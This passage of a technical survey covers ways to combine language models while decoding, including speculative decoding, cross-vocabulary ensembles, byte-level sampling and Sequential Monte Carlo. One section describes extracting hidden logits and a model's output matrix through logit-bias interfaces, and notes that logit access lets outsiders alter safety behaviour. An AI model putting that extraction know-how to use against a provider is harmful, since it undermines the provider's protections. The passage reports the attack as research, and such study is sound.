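CoSD helps when the models have different strengths, but when one model is better overall, it is better to use that model alone. The rule also fails when the model that is wrong is more confident. Wang and colleagues also report that CoSD scores higher than speculative decoding, but their speculative decoding baseline divides the draft model's probability for its token by the assistant's probability for a different token. This is not the exact test, which explains how the baseline could score 14% on a programming benchmark where the assistant alone scored 31%.

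### Drafts for proxy-tuned and contrastive models

In emulated fine-tuning, the small tuned model is a natural choice of draft model because its probabilities are already a factor in the combined distribution. Mitchell and colleagues found that, for Llama 2, the small model's distribution was close to the combined distribution at most tokens and very different at a few. In one answer, the large model's main correction was to the number of calories in a cup of cauliflower.

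The tuned 7B model drafted eight tokens, then the small and large base models processed the whole block. To check the draft, the program sampled from the combined distribution with the same random numbers and kept tokens until the two samples differed. Reusing the random numbers avoids the needless rejections of naive verification and produces the same text as decoding without drafts. Speed on the Reddit questions rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, a factor of nearly 2.5. The tuned 70B model ran at 9.3 tokens per second without drafts, though drafts would speed it up too.

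In contrastive decoding, the draft model can also serve as the weak model, whose scores the formula subtracts. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, used Llama 2 7B in both roles alongside the 70B model. The share of programming problems solved rose from 28.7% with ordinary speculative decoding to 37.2%. They calculated that the method would run 3.32 times as fast as the 70B model alone on GSM8K, but did not time it. The calculation assumes that the small model takes a twentieth as long to run as the large one. The 7B model has a tenth of the parameters, and if it took a tenth as long to run, the calculated speedup would be about 2.8 times.

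Fu and colleagues measured smaller gains. With a mild contrast, where the weak model's logits were multiplied by 0.1, CoS was between 1.11 and 2.23 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding. The gain shrank as the contrast became stronger.

In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used an EAGLE-3 model trained for the strong model to generate the draft, and used the weak model only to check it, so the output still follows the contrastive distribution. The table gives speed-ups over ordinary contrastive decoding for Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-1.7B as the weak model, λ = 0.5 and greedy decoding on an H200.

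| Drafting method | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (Yuan and colleagues) | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Models taking turns (CoS) | 1.25 | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| N-gram lookup | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| EAGLE-3 | 1.98 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.39 |

Drafting with the weak model made decoding slower on two of the four tasks. Low acceptance explains only part of the slowdown, since the weak model sometimes had more drafts accepted than EAGLE-3 did. The weak model also has to run once for every drafted token, which made drafting on MMLU 5 to 12 times slower than with EAGLE-3.

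Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training the draft model to imitate the contrastive distribution instead of the strong model's distribution. In three of four settings, a draft model trained on the strong model's distribution did best, and in the fourth, training on the contrastive distribution gained less than 1%. At 81% of positions, the strong and weak models' log-probabilities for the contrastive top choice differed by less than 1, and the draft model's errors were usually larger than the contrastive correction. A developer can therefore change λ or the weak model without retraining the draft model.

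## Models with different vocabularies or restricted access

Speculative decoding and the combination rules all use the probabilities or logits that two models assign to the same token. The models therefore need the same vocabulary, and the program must be able to read those values. Models from different developers rarely share a vocabulary, and many commercial providers don't reveal their models' logits.

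### Why adding logits needs one vocabulary

Adding two models' logits position by position is meaningless if their vocabularies differ. Position 509 in OLMo 2's list of logits stands for the token "ld", but in another model's list it stands for some other piece of text. The lists also differ in length, from 32,768 tokens for Mixtral 8x22B to 256,000 for Gemma 2.

Matching tokens by their text solves only part of the problem, because two models may begin the same word with different tokens. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, give the example of a question about which American state has the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. One model's top choice for the first token is "M", and the other's is "Mass". Suppose that the first model has no token "Mass", and that both models give "Massachusetts" a probability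 of 0.6 and "Boston", which starts with the token "B", a probability of 0.4. (These numbers are invented.)

| First token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Normalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Mass | not in vocabulary | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Both models prefer Massachusetts, but greedy decoding from either the average or the product would start with "B". With sampling, the average still gives Massachusetts a total probability of 0.60, while the product gives it 0.27 because it excludes every token missing from one of the lists.

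### Averaging over the union of the vocabularies

*Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (Yu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) introduces GaC, which averages the models' predictions over all tokens that appear in at least one vocabulary. If a model's vocabulary lacks a token, that model assigns it a probability of zero. GaC uses the average to pick a token, converts the token's text into each model's own tokens, and appends these to that model's prefix. For example, if GaC picks "Mass", one model might receive "M" and "ass".

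Yu and colleagues argue that such conflicts are rare. They compared several popular models and found that every pair split more than 90% of 5,000 common English words the same way. This is good evidence that conflicts are rare in ordinary English prose, but the word list doesn't cover names, code or other languages.

GaC works well for models of similar strength. Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B each averaged about 68.3 on five benchmarks, and together they scored 71.1. The two models ran in parallel on separate chips, so generating a token took about as long as with Llama-3-70B alone. When Yu and colleagues paired Llama-3-70B with the weaker Qwen1.5-72B, which scored 60.6, the pair scored 68.0, slightly below Llama-3-70B alone.

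When one model is larger, it can write individual tokens instead. In one experiment, Phi-3-mini wrote the text, and Llama-3-70B supplied the next token whenever Phi-3's most likely token had a probability of at most 0.5. Llama wrote 7.6% of the tokens, which raised the average score from 53.4 to 59.2 at about a third of Llama's usual time per token. This avoids the problem of different vocabularies because the program only converts the chosen token's text and never combines two distributions.

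*Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes UniTE, a method that uses only the union of each model's top k tokens and so avoids aligning the full vocabularies. Yao and colleagues found that vocabulary size hardly mattered, and that combinations worked best when the models performed about equally well and answered in a similar style.

However, *When to Ensemble*, by Yun, Ki and colleagues, reports that combining models at every token often makes the result worse in long texts. One reason may be that token conversion can give a model a sequence of tokens that its own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) would never produce.

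### Mapping through shared embeddings

DeePEn, the method of Huang and colleagues, matches tokens through their embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for each token. The embeddings of two models are not directly comparable, but tokens that are similar in one model tend to be similar in the other. The method uses this as follows:

1. Take all tokens that the models share as reference points. The six models in the main experiments had about 18,000 tokens in common.
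2. Describe every token in each vocabulary by how similar its embedding is to each reference token's, and apply a softmax so that the description sums to one.
3. At each step of generation, average these descriptions using the model's next-token probabilities as weights. Each model then has one list of numbers, with one entry per reference token.
4. Average the lists of the different models.
5. Search for the distribution over one "main" model's vocabulary that would produce this combined list. The search starts from the main model's own prediction and takes five gradient steps.

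Huang and colleagues used DeePEn to combine the two best models for each of six benchmarks and gained 1.4 to 2.7 points over the better model alone. They also tested a simpler method that maps each token to the one with the most similar spelling. It did slightly better than DeePEn on two multiple-choice tests, but on GSM8K it scored 18.5, while the better model alone scored 53.9. In the museum example, the simpler method mapped "Mass" to "ass" and answered "assachusetts".

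DeePEn's weak point is the search in its last step. More search steps bring the result closer to the combined list but eventually lower accuracy, and the outcome depends on which model is the main one. The method therefore has no clearly defined target distribution. Yu and colleagues report that it also adds 7 to 29% to the time per token. With four models, a simple majority vote on the finished answers scored 63.2 on GSM8K, compared with 56.2 for DeePEn.

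### Converting token predictions to bytes

Computers store all text as bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn each model's token predictions into a distribution over the next byte. The 256 possible byte values mean the same for every model, so the predictions can again be averaged or multiplied. In the museum example, "M" and "Mass" start with the same byte, so both models give "M" a probability of 0.6. Averaging keeps it at 0.6, and the product raises it to 0.69.

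Predicting the next byte from the first bytes of a model's possible next tokens fails when the text so far stops in the middle of a word. OLMo 2 1B splits "Hello wor" into "Hello" and " wor", then gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005. Its tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token, so "ld" never followed " wor" in training. After "Hello" alone, the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03.

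The correct calculation adds up all the token sequences that could have produced the bytes. The probability that a text begins with the bytes S is

P(S) = Σ p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

where the sum runs over all token sequences whose text begins with S and whose last token is the first to reach the end of S or go past it. The chain rule gives each term. The probability that b is the next byte is then P(S followed by b) / P(S).

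In the next table, S is "Hello wor". The probability of " world" is the real one, and the others are invented.

| Tokens after "Hello" | Probability | Next byte |
|---|---|---|
| " world" | 0.030 | l |
| " work" | 0.006 | k |
| " worry" | 0.003 | r |
| " wor" + "sted" | 0.001 | s |

The total is 0.040, so the next byte is "l" with probability 0.030 / 0.040, or 75%, and "k" with probability 15%. The probability of "Hello" is a factor in every term, so it cancels. If the program samples "k", it drops the sequences that don't fit "Hello work", extends the remaining ones where necessary and repeats the calculation.

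Without further limits, the number of token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. For random passages of 100 characters, a model would have to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens on average. Hayase and colleagues therefore count only sequences that the model's tokenizer would produce. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. A BPE sequence is valid exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is valid. The pair " wor" and "ld" is invalid because the tokenizer would merge across the boundary.

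After this pruning, the remaining sequences differ only in their last few bytes, so they form one long sequence with a few branches at the end. The model can process them in a single pass, much as a target model checks a tree of drafts. For the 100-character passages, this added an average of 0.72 tokens to the usual 23.5.

The calculation is exact except for the small probability that models assign to invalid sequences. Excluding invalid next tokens changed OLMo 2's average prediction loss by less than 0.03%. With the byte method, OLMo 2 1B correctly predicted the next character of English text 81.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the obvious approach. The method requires a BPE tokenizer because the pairwise check does not work for Unigram or WordPiece tokenizers.

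Generating one byte at a time is slow, because the model has to run for every byte. Llama 3.1 8B produced 37 bytes per second this way and 183 with ordinary sampling, a 4.9-fold difference that is close to the number of bytes in an average token. A program that only needs to continue an unfinished word can instead sample one of the possible token sequences and then return to ordinary generation, with no measurable slowdown.

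Converting token probabilities to byte probabilities also affects decoding settings. Choosing the most probable byte at each step can produce a different text from choosing the most probable token. To keep the usual behaviour of temperature or truncation, the program has to apply them to the token probabilities before summing those probabilities by byte.

### Ensembles and proxy-tuning with bytes

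Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte distributions of three small base models, Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. The combination beat the best single model on five of seven tasks. The gains were largest on LAMBADA (from 72.7% to 75.5%), Jeopardy questions (32.7% to 34.7%) and a set of factual statements to complete (68.9% to 71.9%). The other four differences, including two losses, were within the margin of error, which was up to 1.4 points. The best single model varied by task, so averaging is useful when you don't know in advance which model to pick. Chan and colleagues also use bytes when they combine the probabilities of whole texts.

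Predicting bytes also lets developers use proxy-tuning across model families. Hayase and colleagues applied the difference in predictions between OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open instructions), win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
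| MMLU, accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM8K and MMLU, the combination beat both models by more than 20 points. Part of the MMLU gain probably comes from answering in the right format, since the untuned model scored little better than guessing among four options. On open instructions, the combination only tied with the small tuned model, which runs much faster alone. The experiment did not include the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unclear how close the method comes to the effect of direct tuning.

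### Drafting in another vocabulary

*Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) presents three ways to use a draft model whose vocabulary differs from the target model's. All three preserve the target model's distribution.

The first method converts the draft's text into the target's tokens, samples the target's own token at each position, and keeps the draft up to the first difference. This is the naive verification described earlier, which has no disadvantage with greedy decoding but rejects many good drafts with sampling.

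The second method lets the draft model propose only tokens that both vocabularies contain. The program sets the draft's other probabilities to zero, renormalises, and applies the standard acceptance rule. The acceptance rate is then

α = Σ min(p(v), q(v) / Q), with the sum running over the shared tokens,

where Q is the draft model's total probability for those tokens. This can't exceed the probability that the target gives to the shared tokens. If 15% of the target's probability falls on tokens that the draft model lacks, the program keeps at most 85% of drafts, however good the draft model is.

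The size of the overlap between two vocabularies can be a poor guide to how many of the tokens in actual text they share. The small draft model Vicuna-68M has only 12% of Gemma 2's tokens in its vocabulary, but these include 99% of the Gemma tokens that occurred in a sample of summarisation prompts. Between Phi-3-medium and Qwen2-0.5B, the corresponding share for long documents was only 25%.

The third method applies the standard rule to strings. For each target token v, it replaces q(v) with the probability that the drafted text begins with v after conversion. This keeps more drafts than exact matching, but it requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways the draft model could have written v. With the vocabulary of Qwen2-7B, there are 14 ways to write "hello", and calculating the sum takes 16 runs of the draft model. Timor and colleagues consider the method practical only for draft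 models with very short tokens.

Timor and colleagues say that all three methods often have lower acceptance rates than drafting in the same vocabulary. They report speeds but not measured acceptance rates. The table gives speed-ups over ordinary decoding, averaged over 30 prompts. When the draft model had a different vocabulary, they used the exact-matching method at temperature 0 and the shared-token method at temperature 1.

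| Target model and task | Temperature | Draft with another vocabulary | Draft with the same vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, code (The Stack) | 0 | 2.91 (Tiny StarCoder) | 3.20 (CodeLlama-7B) |
| Phi-4, long documents | 0 | 1.59 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, news summaries | 0 | 1.38 (Vicuna-68M) | 0.94 (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Gemma-2-9B, news summaries | 1 | 1.30 (Vicuna-68M) | 1.13 (Gemma-2-2B) |
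| Llama-3.1-8B, news summaries | 1 | 0.71 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 1.18 (Llama-3.2-1B) |

For Gemma-2-9B, drafting with a tiny model that has a different vocabulary was faster than drafting with the smallest model in Gemma's own family, which is too slow to be a good draft model. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a suitable small model in its own family, drafting with Qwen made generation slower than using no draft model. The high speed-ups for CodeLlama depend on a slow baseline. Ordinary decoding took 132 milliseconds per token on The Stack but 31 on HumanEval, where drafting with Tiny StarCoder gave a speed-up of 1.04 times.

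A draft model with a different vocabulary is therefore mainly useful when the target model's family has no small model that is fast enough. Hugging Face's Transformers library now uses exact text matching by default when the two models' vocabularies differ.

### Steering a model through a commercial interface

A model's owner may return only the most probable tokens and their log-probabilities. DExperts still reduced toxicity under this restriction on GPT-3 Ada, whose interface returned the top 100 tokens. Small experts built from GPT-2 could steer Ada because the two model families share a vocabulary. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.515 to 0.111, and the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293, about as good as the results for GPT-2. DExperts truncates the base model's distribution before adding the experts' logits, so it loses little when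 the interface returns only the top tokens.

Restricted access can limit proxy-tuning more, because the method sometimes promotes tokens that are extremely unlikely under the base model. Liu, Han and colleagues tried it on a version of GPT-3.5 whose interface returned only the top five log-probabilities. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and they wanted it to answer questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. Their expert was a Llama 2 7B model trained further on news articles, and the anti-expert was the original Llama 2 7B.

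The interface also couldn't continue a partly written answer, so the program couldn't choose one token and then request the next. Liu, Han and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions, which need only a single letter from A to D. This also reduced the vocabulary problem to matching four letters. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the expert alone scored only 37.2%. The gain is statistically significant, but the test was favourable because they had searched for ten articles on each test question and trained the expert on those articles. The test doesn't show how well a general collection of recent news would work.

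Preventing users from having a model continue a text they supply can be as serious a restriction as hiding its logits, because every method that combines models token by token has to feed the chosen token back to all of them. When model weights are public, users can do this and read all the logits on their own hardware.

### What logits reveal about a model

Logits also contain information about the model itself. In a typical language model, the last layer multiplies a hidden vector by a fixed matrix to produce the logits. The hidden vector may have a few thousand entries, while the list of logits has tens or hundreds of thousands, so every list is a combination of the same few thousand columns of the matrix. Someone who collects enough complete lists can work out the length of the hidden vector and reconstruct the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

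Withholding probabilities does not fully prevent this. Some interfaces return only text but let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The bias that a token needs to overtake the top token equals the gap between their logits, so users can measure these gaps with repeated queries. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding errors can also reveal the constant shared by all logits, which the probabilities cannot reveal because it cancels in the softmax. The attack worked on all 128 test inputs for Qwen3-0.6B in each of three serving programs. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong reconstructed the whole output matrix of a small model up to a change of coordinates. According to them, subtracting the largest logit before adding the biases prevents the constant from leaking, but users can still measure the gaps.

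Liu, Han and colleagues encourage companies to share output probabilities so that customers can adapt a model without receiving its parameters. The same access also lets outsiders change the model's behaviour, including its safety behaviour, in ways its developer did not intend.

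## Combining token by token or over whole texts

Nearly all the methods so far combine models one token at a time and renormalise at every step. But a goal such as "text that is probable under both models" is about whole texts. Combining the probabilities of whole texts (string-level combination) generally gives a different distribution from combining token probabilities at every step.

### An example with two-token texts

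Suppose every text has two tokens, first x or y and then a or b. Two models both give x and y probabilities of 0.5 each. After x, the first model gives a and b probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After y, both models give a and b probabilities of 0.5 each.

The token-level product starts with x half the time, because the models agree about the first token. After x, the multiplied probabilities are both 0.09 and renormalise to 0.5 each, so all four texts are equally likely. The string-level product multiplies the probabilities of the finished texts and normalises once.

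| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Multiplied | String-level product | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xa | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| xb | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| ya | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| yb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |

Only 26% of texts now start with x, because no text that starts with x is probable under both models. The token-level rule picks x before the models disagree, and renormalising then removes any sign of the disagreement.

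In general, let Z(x) be the sum of the multiplied probabilities over the vocabulary after prefix x. The token-level product gives a text the probability

p₁(text) × p₂(text) / [Z(first prefix) × Z(second prefix) × …],

while the string-level product divides p₁(text) × p₂(text) by the same number for every text. The two agree only if the sums in the bracket multiply to the same value along every text. In the example, the sum at the second token is 0.18 after x and 0.5 after y. Dividing by the smaller number favours the texts on which the models disagreed.

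Hard constraints show the same problem in an extreme form, because they multiply each token's probability by one or zero. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, had a model continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Banning only the tokens that break the rule produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The model could write "mortg" because it has five letters, but finishing the word would have exceeded the limit.

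The plain string-level product penalises uncertainty as well as disagreement. Suppose that after y both models spread their probability evenly over the same 100 tokens. They still agree completely, but the sum after y drops to 0.01, and 95% of texts start with x. With exponents of ½, the sum after y is 1 in both versions of the example and the sum after x is 0.6, so 37.5% of texts start with x.

### A family of combination rules

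Chan and colleagues place the average and the product in one family of string-level rules, the generalised means:

q(text) = [Σ wₖ pₖ(text)^m]^(1/m) / Z,

where the weights wₖ sum to one and the number m selects the rule. Each rule gives the distribution q that lies closest to the models by a particular measure. The last column applies the rules to the example, with equal weights.

| m | Rule | What it minimises | Texts starting with x |
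|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | the largest value of log(q/pₖ) for any text and model | 17% |
| 0 (limit) | Product | Σ wₖ D(q‖pₖ) | 37.5% |
| 1 | Average | Σ wₖ D(pₖ‖q) | 50% |
| ∞ | Maximum | the largest value of log(pₖ/q) for any text and model | 64% |

For other values of m, the measure is

[1 − Σ q(text)^(1−m) × pₖ(text)^m] / [m(1−m)],

with the sum running over all texts. To find the best q, take the weighted sum of this measure over the models, differentiate it with respect to q(text), and require that the probabilities sum to one. This gives q(text)^(−m) × Σ wₖ pₖ(text)^m = constant, which rearranges to the generalised mean. When m is zero or negative, a text that one model rules out gets zero probability. When m is positive, every text that at least one model considers possible keeps some probability.

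Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues introduced the idea of deriving a combination from a minimisation, and applied it to next tokens in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*. They minimise Σ λₖ D(q‖pₖ) over q at each prefix, and the solution is a product of the pₖ with exponents λₖ / Σ λ. Users write it as a sum, such as M + λE − λA for DExperts with base model M, expert E and anti-expert A. A classifier C doesn't output a distribution over tokens, so Dekoninck and colleagues normalise its scores over the vocabulary and subtract a uniform distribution with the same weight. This leaves the total weight unchanged, so M + C is FUDGE.

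They also let the weights differ between tokens, which leads to the union operator. It takes the larger of two models' probabilities for each token. Subtracting λ times the union of the ordinary model p and a toxic version of it p_toxic (the same model with a prompt that asks for toxic text) leaves a token's weight unchanged if the toxic version does not favour it. Otherwise, the weight becomes

p(v) × [p(v) / p_toxic(v)]^(λ/(1−λ)).

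At λ = 0.96 the exponent is 24, so a token that the toxic prompt makes only 10% more probable keeps about a tenth of its weight. When Llama 2 13B replied to toxic messages from the forum 4chan, average toxicity was 0.288 without steering, 0.234 with FUDGE's formula, 0.208 with ordinary subtraction and 0.201 with the union. Adding a small classifier term to the union lowered it to 0.172. GPT-4, asked to judge toxicity and relevance, preferred replies from the union alone only slightly more often than those from ordinary subtraction (40% of cases against 38%).

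### Why averaging whole texts cannot beat the best model

Suppose each possible answer is either right or wrong. The expected accuracy of a string-level average is the total probability that it gives to right answers:

Σ q(text) = Σ wₖ × [Σ pₖ(text)] = Σ wₖ × (accuracy of model k),

where the sums over texts include only right answers. A weighted average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them, so the combination cannot be more accurate than its best member. With equal weights, it scores exactly the mean.

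A product has no such limit. If two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.5 but split the rest as (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4) between two wrong answers, their plain product gives the right answer a probability of about 0.76 after normalization. A product can also do worse than both models, for example when both favor the same wrong answer.

The proof doesn't cover ensembles that average at every token, although Chan and colleagues use the bound to explain why earlier ensembles of this kind fell below their best model when the members differed widely in accuracy. Sampling from a string-level average means picking one model at random to write the whole text, whereas a token-level average amounts to picking again at every token. Suppose the right answer has two tokens, and one model always gets only the first right and the other only the second. Both models score zero and so does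 their string-level average, but the token-level average is right a quarter of the time. The bound also assumes sampling. If a program instead picks the answer with the highest average probability, averaging can cancel out errors that the models don't share. The gains that Yu and colleagues reported for GaC are therefore compatible with the theorem.

### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

To sample from a string-level product directly, a program would have to sum over every possible continuation before choosing each token. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) approximates this by writing many texts at once and discarding the unpromising ones along the way. For a product with exponents of one, it works as follows:

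1. Start N empty texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend every particle by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the token-level product.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by p₁(v | x) × p₂(v | x) and divide it by the probability with which the proposal chose v. If the proposal is the token-level product, the result is the sum Z(x) that renormalising had removed.
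4. Compute the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w now stands for the particles' weights. If it is below a chosen share of N, resample: draw N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and then give all of them the same weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all texts are finished, then output one of them at random in proportion to the weights.

With 1,000 particles in the example, about 500 start with x and 500 with y. The second token multiplies the weight of each x particle by 0.18 and each y particle by 0.5. The x particles then have 90 / (90 + 250) of the total weight, which is the correct 26%. The effective sample size is 819, so a program with a threshold of 90% would resample and continue with about 265 x particles and 735 y particles.

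Step 3 corrects the choice of x only after it has been made. In a long text, all particles may make the same bad choice early on, and reweighting cannot recover texts that none of them started. Resampling concentrates computation on promising texts, but it also fills the set with copies that share the same opening. To restore variety, *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis–Hastings steps, which propose random changes to the particles and accept or reject them.

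As N grows, the distribution of the output converges to the string-level target. The particles also give an estimate of Z, the target's normalising constant, that is correct on average for any N. With a single particle, the weights have no effect and SMC reduces to sampling from the proposal.

### How many particles are enough?

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error for a base model steered by a reward. For texts of L steps, the total variation distance between the output of SMC and its target is at most

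L × √(A × (E + 1) / N),

where A is the largest factor by which the target raises a next token's probability above the base model's, and E measures the error in the estimated value of unfinished texts. For 100 steps, A = 2 and perfect estimates, the bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 only with two million particles. Practical systems use ten to a hundred, so the theorem is more useful for showing what matters than for choosing N. In experiments that varied A and E separately, both predicted the sampling error well.

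*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result. If the estimated values violate the consistency condition by up to a factor of 1 + ε at each token, the computation any sampler needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2L/3). With errors of 10% per token, this expression is about 570 for 100 tokens and 4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. The two results are compatible because Golowich and colleagues assume that E stays bounded over the whole text, while small errors at each token can accumulate without limit.

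### Learned look-ahead

Sampling becomes much more efficient if the program can estimate early how a prefix's continuations will score. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network, called a twist function, to make this estimate. They consider targets of the form p(text) × φ(text), where p is the base model's probability and φ scores the finished text. The ideal twist for a prefix is the average of φ over the base model's continuations. When φ is the probability that the text has an attribute, this average is what a perfect FUDGE classifier would predict. For the product in the example, φ is the second model's probability of the text, and the ideal twist is 0.09 for x and 0.25 for y. Choosing the first token in proportion to 0.5 × 0.09 for x and 0.5 × 0.25 for y gives x 26% of the time, and no later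 correction is needed.

Twisted SMC multiplies each next-token probability by the twist of the resulting prefix and uses the product as the proposal. The weights compensate for errors in the twist, and the true φ replaces the twist at the last token. A poor twist therefore makes sampling less efficient but leaves the target unchanged, whereas FUDGE has no weights to correct a poor classifier. The twist doesn't have to be learned; *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests rewarding partial sentences that contain words typical of the desired construction.

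Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising it on prefixes of texts from the target and lowering it on prefixes that the current twisted model produces too often. In one test, meant to find rare failures, a small story-writing model had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Generating stories and discarding unsuitable ones could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. SMC with a learned twist needed far fewer, and fewest when the twist also shaped the proposal, in which case resampling made no further difference.

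They also measured how far single samples from the twisted proposal, drawn without weighting or resampling, were from the target. The task was to generate one-star reviews beginning "I bought this" with GPT-2 Medium.

| Training method | D(q‖target) | D(target‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FUDGE's classifier training | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| DPG (fine-tuned model) | 0.72 | 0.57 |
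| PPO (fine-tuned model) | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Contrastive training came closest to the target here. But when the task was to fill a gap so that a given continuation followed naturally, DPG did much better, scoring 13.3 against 23.9 on the first measure. Look-ahead is therefore not always better than training a model for the task.

### Evidence for combining whole texts

Chan and colleagues first tested whether it matters if models are combined token by token or over whole texts, using an experiment adapted from Lew and colleagues. They treated GPT-2 with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" as two models, and looked for completions that suit both. They generated 200 completions with beam search under the token-level product and scored each one both token by token and as a whole text. The token-level score was too high for "a great guy", which starts with words that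 are common after either prompt, and too low for "Carl Sagan".

As a check, they scored the same completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The string-level scores correlated with these at 0.958 and the token-level scores at 0.090, which is not significantly different from zero. These results come from one pair of prompts and a small model. The high correlation may also be partly due to GPT-2 assigning some completions higher probability than others after any of the three prompts.

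The main experiment used SMC with ten particles to combine two prompts for the same model on 100 problems from each of five tasks. Each score is the percentage of the final weight on correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, better prompt | Llama, product | Qwen2.5 7B, better prompt | Qwen, product | Phi-4, better prompt | Phi-4, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 41.2 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
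| Database queries | 36.9 | 41.9 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 36.4 | 35.7 |
| JSON documents | 86.1 | 88.9 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.6 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
| MMLU | 58.3 | 54.5 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

The product beat the better prompt in eight of 15 cases. Chan and colleagues name MMLU as the exception, where the product lost for all three models, but the product also lost in four other cases, most clearly for Qwen on GSM8K. Still, the better prompt is a demanding baseline, since a user may not know in advance which prompt that is. Combining helped most on problems that both prompts solved some of the time. There is little to gain if one prompt almost always succeeds or both almost always fail.

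The choice of rule mattered more consistently. The product beat the average in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. The minimum did about as well as the product, and the maximum was usually the worst.

The bound on averages also provides a check on the sampler, because an equal-weight average should score the mean of the two prompts' scores. It came close in most cases, but for Phi-4 on GSM8K it scored 3.9 when the mean was 10.4. Ten particles did not approximate the target well there, so the product's jump to 33.1 deserves some caution.

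These comparisons mostly show the value of the product. There is less evidence that string-level sampling itself helps. When Phi-4 sorted words, the token-level product scored 26.2, the same as the better prompt, and SMC raised this to 28.5. For the product and the minimum, accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and level off at about ten. Turning off resampling changed the minimum's scores by less than one point, so most of the gain came from the weights.

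Sampling more faithfully from a reward model's target distribution does not always give better answers, because that distribution is only a proxy for correctness. Golowich and colleagues found that SMC with 32 particles beat picking the best of 32 complete answers on most of a set of maths problems, but accuracy was often higher where the value estimates were further from the ideal ones.

The method is also slow. Writing one JSON document took 0.33 seconds with Llama alone, 1.93 seconds with the token-level combination, 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.5 seconds with 75. Combining models with different vocabularies byte by byte took 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles. With the compute SMC uses, a user could instead sample about ten complete answers from one prompt and take a majority vote. Chan and colleagues did not include this baseline in their comparison.

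### Which methods inherit the error

The discrepancy matters most for methods that derive their formula for whole texts and then apply it token by token. Proxy-tuning, GenARM, decoding-time realignment and multi-objective decoding all do this. Its size depends on how much the normalising sum varies between prefixes. In proxy-tuning, the sum is

Σ p_large(v | x) × π_small(v | x) / p_small(v | x).

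If the large and small base models were identical, this sum would equal 1 at every prefix and the method would be exact. The more the two base models differ, the more the sum can vary. FUDGE avoids the error only if its classifier is perfect.

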